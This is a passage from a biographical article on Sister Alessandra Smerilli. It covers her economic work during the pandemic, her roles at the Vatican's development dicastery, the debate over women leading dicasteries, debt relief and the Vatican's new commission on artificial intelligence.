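He died the following April. The next world meeting, at Castel Gandolfo near Rome in November 2025, was the first without him and the first outside Assisi. The organisers expected more than 600 participants from over 60 countries, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the event “Restarting the Economy”* (2025). Sorrentino was now president of the foundation, with Bruni as vice-president and Santori as head of the scientific committee. Another official, Avelino Chicoma Bundo Chico, spoke for Smerilli's dicastery. In *Message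 of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025), the new pope encouraged the young people to carry on and to look at new things from the point of view of those society discards.

*The Pope's Call and the Response of Economy of Francesco* (2025), written by the organisers, describes two proposals that came out of the meeting. Under "Goal 0", governments would take account of "spiritual capital", meaning people's deeper motives and sense of purpose, in pursuing all the United Nations' development goals. The World Fraternity Report, which the foundation plans to publish every year, is an attempt to measure fraternity within and between countries using international data. Because it is an index, outsiders can examine it in a way that they cannot examine a pact. They may well question how much of it is new, since its ingredients include trust, civic participation and honest institutions, which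 economists have studied for decades as social capital.

In July 2026 the organisers counted over 1,000 active participants, twelve villages and more than 50 local groups. Bruni had reported almost the same number of active members in October 2020, when he called the network the largest movement of young economists and entrepreneurs in the world. The two counts may not use the same definition, but they suggest that the network has become better organised without growing much. Its academic work continues. The foundation's *At the Roots of Economic Ethics* (2026) announced a May 2026 conference on Franciscan economic ethics with more than 100 scholars and practitioners from over 30 countries.

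### The commission and its economy taskforce

On 20 March 2020, with Italy in lockdown, Francis asked the development dicastery to create a commission on COVID-19. He wanted it to express the Church's concern for people in the pandemic and to propose answers to the social and economic problems that would follow, according to ANS's *More weapons or more health for all?* (2020). Cardinal Peter Turkson, then the dicastery's prefect, presided over the commission, and the Argentine priest Augusto Zampini coordinated it.

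The commission had five working groups. The second, "Looking to the Future with Creativity", did the research and had taskforces on the economy, health, ecology, security and migration. Smerilli coordinated the economy taskforce, which met weekly and produced short papers in three parts, See, Judge and Act, a method long familiar in Catholic social action.

The taskforce's first paper, the Vatican COVID-19 Commission's *Executive summary* (2020) of 14 April, was about debt. Poor countries were losing export income just as they needed money for hospitals, and investors were withdrawing faster than in 2008. The taskforce proposed extensive standstills, which pause repayments, and outright reductions in what these countries owed. It wanted the same for indebted households, because a family that only pauses its mortgage payments owes more when the pause ends. It also recommended zero interest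 rates and more public control of finance in developing countries, but these proposals are more disputable, and the paper gives hardly any argument for them.

The day after the paper's date, the finance ministers of the G20 countries agreed to let the poorest states suspend payments on loans from other governments. The agreement cannot be credited to the taskforce, because the IMF and the World Bank had called for a suspension in March, and the paper itself mentions that they and the G20 were already acting on debt. The G20 also did much less than the taskforce wanted. Forty-eight countries postponed about $13 billion in payments by the end of 2021, but they still owed the money, and private lenders hardly took part.

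Later papers dealt with jobs. On 21 April the Vatican COVID-19 Commission drew attention to informal workers, about 70 per cent of the labour force in developing countries, who had no legal or social protection if they lost their income. In May it turned to Europe, where up to 50 million jobs were at risk of lower pay, temporary leave or dismissal, according to the consultants McKinsey.

### "If instead of doing the arms race"

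Smerilli presented her best-known proposal on 7 July 2020, at a briefing published as the Holy See Press Office's *Preparing the future, building peace in the time of Covid-19* (2020). She said that health systems had proved too weak even in rich countries and that "right now we need a vaccine". She called health a global common good, to which everyone has an equal right and for which everyone is equally responsible. She suggested that the money could come from military spending, and asked what would happen if states raced towards "food, health and work security" rather than to arm. She pointed out that a family with a sick member would spend whatever it had on treatment.

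In the Press Office's English text of the speech, she expects the recession to displace "billions of jobs". That number looks wrong, since it would be a large part of all the jobs in the world. ANS has "millions and millions", which is much more plausible.

Smerilli said that states arm because they fear one another or want to be ahead, and that the race stops only through "a collective will of self-limitation". She therefore asked for a pact to move military spending into health. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma she had studied, and the pact asks governments to think as "we". In her own model, however, a state would gain by cheating on the pact, and she did not say how the others would find out or respond. Alessio Pecorario, who led the security taskforce, made the more practical suggestion of renewing arms control, which had cut military budgets a generation earlier.

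Governments did not make such a pact. Pecorario put world military spending in 2019 at $1.9 trillion, about 300 times the budget of the World Health Organization. By 2024 military spending had risen to about $2.7 trillion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. When vaccines arrived, rich countries bought most of the early doses.

Catholic News Agency reported that at the July briefing Smerilli also objected to the word "recovery" and preferred to speak of regenerating the economy. In September, she explained in ANS's *Real challenge of post-Covid-19 economy* (2020) that she doubted it was useful to restart "doing exactly what we did before".

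Zampini returned to his diocese in August 2021, saying the commission was ready for a new phase. On 26 August Francis made Smerilli its delegate in his place, the same day he named her interim secretary of the dicastery. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis names religious sister to No. 2 position* lists a management team of three: Turkson, Smerilli and Fabio Baggio, a priest from the dicastery's migrants section. Smerilli had been running one taskforce and now helped run the whole commission, but its busiest period was over. Turkson left the dicastery a few months later. The Holy See Press Office still described her as the commission's delegate in September 2022, and the commission seems to have lapsed later without a formal closure.

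## Her work and public positions at the development dicastery

Pope Francis created the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development by merging four offices of the Curia. Justice and Peace had worked on social teaching, Cor Unum had handled humanitarian relief, and the other two had looked after migrants and health workers. Francis signed the decree in August 2016 and it took effect on 1 January 2017, so some accounts date the dicastery to 2016.

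Smerilli joined on 24 March 2021 as undersecretary for faith and development. That June and July, at Francis's request, Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago evaluated the dicastery, which had about 70 employees. The Dominican sister Helen Alford and the management consultant Pier Francesco Pinelli assisted him. On 26 August, Francis made Smerilli secretary ad interim. She replaced two priests, the secretary Bruno Marie Duffé and his deputy Augusto Zampini. Duffé was expected to leave, but Zampini's departure surprised many in the Vatican, and America (2021) could not establish whether it was connected to the evaluation.

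Smerilli was the dicastery's second-ranking official, as Catholic News Agency reported, though some reports at the time called her its head. Cardinal Peter Turkson was still prefect. The magazine America accurately called her the highest-ranking woman in the Roman Curia. Women had been undersecretaries before, but none had been secretary of a major department, and no woman became a prefect until 2025.

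Turkson left at the end of 2021. Michael Czerny, a Jesuit cardinal who had worked in the migrants section, took over as interim prefect. In April 2022 Francis confirmed him as prefect and Smerilli as secretary. Her five-year term would have ended in early 2027.

### The reorganisation

Czerny and Smerilli inherited an office whose structure still reflected the merger of the old councils. Those councils had divided the work by subject, and migrants had their own section. The dicastery now has three programmatic sections, which correspond to stages of work: Listening and Dialogue, Research and Reflection, and Communication and Restitution. "Restitution" seems to mean giving the results back to the local churches that raised the problem.

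An office might understandably prefer this. If drought drives farm workers off their land, their bishop faces problems of ecology, employment, health and migration at once, and under the old arrangement he might have had to write to several offices. The sequence also resembles the See, Judge and Act method that Smerilli's economy taskforce had used during the pandemic. But specialists may no longer have a clear place in the office, and a hospital expert, for example, may spend her time on process.

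When Smerilli became prefect, Czerny said that her work as secretary, a role he likened to a chief executive's, had helped to "completely rethink and reorganize the structure". He led the reorganisation himself, so he is not an impartial judge of it, and the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development gave no measure of whether local churches now get faster or better help. But his description shows that Smerilli's main job for five years was management. Most of her work in those years was internal and left little public record.

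### Prefect and pro-prefect

Smerilli's promotion took effect on 1 September 2026. Jozef Barlaš, a canon lawyer who had spent five years at the Secretariat of State, succeeded her as secretary. Cardinal Fabio Baggio, formerly an undersecretary, became pro-prefect, with a special assignment to the Laudato Si' Center for Higher Education, part of an ecological project at Castel Gandolfo.

An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Smerilli's appointment as Leo's first major appointment of a woman to the Holy See hierarchy. The University of East Anglia, where she took her second doctorate, called her the third woman to lead a dicastery. The university's count seems right. Francis had put Sister Simona Brambilla in charge of the dicastery for religious orders in January 2025, and Leo had chosen Montse Alvarado, of the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, as the next prefect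 for communication a few weeks before he appointed Smerilli. Smerilli is therefore the third woman, and the second religious sister, to become a prefect.

Brambilla also has a cardinal as pro-prefect, Ángel Fernández Artime. Elise Allen noted that the Vatican did not fully explain Artime's role when Francis appointed the pair. Many observers concluded that Brambilla was in charge and that Artime's signature would prevent arguments about whether her decisions were valid. There was a precedent in the same department, where a priest served alongside Sister Enrica Rosanna when she became undersecretary in 2004.

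The arguments are about where authority in the Church comes from. A prefect gives orders that others, including bishops, must obey. According to the Catholic news site Crux, such powers of governance require Holy Orders, which women cannot receive. The case for this view is serious. The Second Vatican Council taught that a bishop receives the offices of sanctifying, teaching and governing at his consecration. Canon 129 of the Code of Canon Law describes the ordained as qualified for the power of governance and lets lay people "cooperate" in its exercise. On the strictest reading, a pope cannot give a sister that power, just as he cannot authorise her to say Mass.

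Francis took the other side in *Praedicate Evangelium*, his 2022 constitution for the Curia, which says that "any member of the faithful can preside over a Dicastery". Gianfranco Ghirlanda, a Jesuit canon lawyer who is now a cardinal, defended the change when the Vatican presented the text, arguing that the power to govern comes from the mission a person receives and not from ordination. A dicastery has no authority of its own, because its officials act in the pope's name with power he has lent them. If that is so, the prefect need not be ordained as long as the pope is.

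Ghirlanda's side can also point to practice. Lay people serve as judges in Church courts, and canon law counts judging as part of governance. For centuries the abbesses of Las Huelgas, near Burgos in Spain, licensed priests to preach and hear confessions in their territory, until Pius IX abolished their jurisdiction in the 1870s. Opponents can answer that a lay judge only cooperates with ordained colleagues on a panel, and that Pius was correcting an anomaly. Canon law doesn't settle the matter, because "cooperate" could mean assisting those who govern or holding a share of their power.

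Francis's sentence is qualified too, since whether a lay person can preside depends on the dicastery's competence and the power of governance it needs. He did not list the dicasteries that require a cleric, and appointing a pro-prefect lets popes put off that decision. Baggio's signature adds nothing if Ghirlanda is right, but it may make a document valid if his opponents are. In that case, it is unclear in what sense Smerilli governs.

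The Catholic Herald's *Leo names religious sister to lead Vatican dicastery* (2026) called the compromise "somewhat farcical" and "a clumsy form of ecclesial DEI". The first complaint has some force, since prefects do not usually need a cardinal at their side, but the second is unfair to Smerilli, who had already managed the dicastery's daily work for five years. The Herald also conceded that fewer documents need a cleric's signature at the development dicastery than in Brambilla's department. Brambilla's department makes binding decisions about religious orders and their members, whereas Smerilli's mostly advises, studies and supports. The legal question is therefore less pressing in her case, but it would become urgent if a pope wanted a woman to run the department that appoints bishops.

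### Government, poverty and the common good

As secretary, Smerilli continued to take part in public events as an economist. In March 2025 she participated in Pact4Future, an Italian forum, and that summer in the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious groups together to discuss the agenda of the world's largest economies. In May 2026 she went to Spain on a mission on the central importance of integral human development.

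Smerilli set out her idea of government most fully in a lecture in Rome on 25 June 2026, five days before the pope promoted her. The Luiss School of Government, then celebrating its fifteenth anniversary, gave her an honorary master's degree in international public affairs. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Honorary Master’s Degree awarded to Sr. Alessandra Smerilli* (2026) reports the lecture, "Creating the Possible". She opened it with a mission to India and argued that people can create possibilities even in circumstances that seem to rule them out.

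"To govern means to direct a society toward a desirable future," she said. In her view, a government should look for kinds of human development that do not exist yet, create the conditions for them, and remove whatever obstructs growth and innovation. Her Italian audience may have recognised the last part from Article 3 of Italy's constitution, which makes it the Republic's duty to remove the economic and social obstacles that prevent the full development of the human person.

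This gives government a larger role than one might expect from a civil economist. In her 2018 interviews Smerilli had emphasised what firms and communities could do for the unemployed, but here she wanted public authorities to decide on a direction. She said that everyone should choose the desirable future, and that people on the margins should be protagonists of public policy as well as its recipients. The principle is attractive, but she did not explain how a finance ministry would apply it, or what should happen when people on the margins want different things.

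Her insistence on including everyone fits the way civil economists define the common good. Stefano Zamagni describes it as the product of each person's good, which falls to zero if anyone is left with nothing. He contrasts it with the "total good", a sum in which large gains for some people can make up for the ruin of others.

If one policy leaves three people with 8, 8 and 0, and another leaves them with 4 each, the first has the larger sum (16 against 12) but the second has the larger product (64 against 0). Zamagni's image explains why a civil economist would reject the first policy even though it creates more wealth. Taken literally, though, it still permits a great deal of inequality as long as no one is left with nothing. A third policy that leaves the three with 10, 10 and 1 has a product of 100 and beats the equal division.

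In October 2025 Pope Leo published *Dilexi te*, an exhortation on love for the poor. Smerilli told Revista Ecclesia, a Spanish Catholic magazine, that charity towards the poor belongs to the heart of the Gospel and not to a particular pontificate. She found a deep harmony between Pope Francis's and Leo's contributions to the text. Her point matters in practice for her office, which critics associate with Francis and with left-leaning policies, because if care for the poor were only one pope's preference, his successor could wind it down.

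### Debt in the Jubilee year

Debt was among the dicastery's main economic subjects in 2025, a Jubilee year. The Catholic Church normally celebrates a Jubilee, or holy year, every 25 years. In the Bible, a jubilee was a time for freeing slaves and returning land to the families that had lost it. Campaigners used the Jubilee of 2000 to press for debt relief, and international programmes eventually cancelled more than $100 billion owed by some of the poorest countries.

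For the 2025 Jubilee, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development publicised "Turn Debt into Hope", a campaign by the Catholic aid confederation Caritas Internationalis. It also took up the remission of "ecological debt", which rich countries are said to owe poor ones for using more than their share of the earth's resources and of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon. In his message for the World Day of Peace that January, Francis asked rich countries to forgive poor countries' debts to them in recognition of this ecological debt.

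The argument is strongest for a country that borrows to rebuild after a storm made worse by emissions from elsewhere, because it pays interest to people who helped cause the damage. But debt relief is a poorly targeted way to compensate for environmental harm, since the countries that borrowed most are not always the ones that suffered most. A poor island that borrowed little would receive little. Lenders who expect to lose their money may also charge more for future loans. Supporters can reply that grants would be better targeted but that rich countries have been slow to give them, while cancelling a debt requires only a signature.

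The pope's claim about ecological debt goes further than Smerilli's taskforce did in 2020. The taskforce argued for debt standstills and reductions because countries had immediate needs during the pandemic, an argument that does not depend on any country owing another for the climate.

### Her first months as prefect

Smerilli's first autumn in charge of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development shows how wide her remit has become. In October 2026 the dicastery published material on the Church's commitment to mental health, and Smerilli spoke to women religious in Chicago. In early November she was on a mission in Argentina. Later that month the dicastery turned to the pastoral care of Roma people in Europe.

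Her message for World Fisheries Day, published on 9 November, was titled "See, Protect, Stay Close". Fishing is a natural concern for a dicastery that deals with labour and migration. Crews often come from poor countries and work far from inspectors, and the International Labour Organization has estimated that at least 128,000 fishers are in forced labour.

New consultors, who advise the dicastery from outside, arrived in August, and new undersecretaries followed on 5 November. Smerilli therefore began with a largely new team, though she had worked with Barlaš every day for seven months and with Baggio for much longer.

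### Artificial intelligence

Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He dated it 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers, and published it ten days later. Leo applies the principles of Catholic social teaching to AI, including subsidiarity and the belief that the earth's goods are meant for everyone. He warns that technology separated from ethics could make decisions about life and death faster and more impersonal, and could make force seem an immediate and workable option.

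These arguments are Leo's, and Smerilli's position at the dicastery is not a reason to attribute them to her. Her best-documented views on automation are her 2018 remarks on robots and retraining, which concerned employment and came several years before chatbots were in general use. She expected jobs to grow where new technology arrived freely, but she assumed machines that replaced particular tasks. In those remarks, she did not address whether jobs would also grow with systems that can do much of a skilled person's work.

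The website of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development lists two of her activities as prefect under artificial intelligence: the Argentine mission and the Chicago address. The headline for the Chicago address is "The data arrived late. You were already there", which seems to mean that the sisters saw people's needs before those needs appeared in the statistics. This is a point about the limits of data and doesn't amount to a position on how anyone should build or regulate AI.

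Her institutional connection with AI is clearer. In May 2026 Leo set up the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the Vatican bodies that study or use AI. Reports give different dates for its creation because they refer to different steps. Leo approved it after an audience with Czerny on 3 May, according to Angelus News. The rescript recording his decision is dated 12 May, and the Vatican released it on 16 May.

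The commission on artificial intelligence has seven members, made up of four dicasteries (human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication) and three pontifical academies (life, sciences and social sciences). The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which runs Vatican City, send observers. Isabella H. de Carvalho (2026) reported in *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence* that the development dicastery would coordinate the work for a year. The pope can renew that term or choose another institution.

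The commission first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome, while Smerilli was still secretary. Czerny opened the meeting and spoke about the unprecedented pace of AI, its effect on human dignity, the Church's growing dialogue with technology companies and the response to the encyclical. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the members discussed making an inventory of existing projects and writing guidelines for the use of AI inside the Holy See. These tasks are modest, and the commission has no power over companies or governments, but dioceses, schools and Catholic hospitals could copy guidelines written for the Vatican's own offices.

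When Smerilli became prefect in September, she also became responsible for coordinating the commission. She passed that responsibility to Czerny, who had turned 80 in July and retired as prefect, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), so reports in November still named him as the commission's president. Her dicastery remains the coordinating institution, and Czerny leads the work under a mandate from her. This kept the commission under the man who had run it from the beginning and left Smerilli free for the rest of her very large portfolio.
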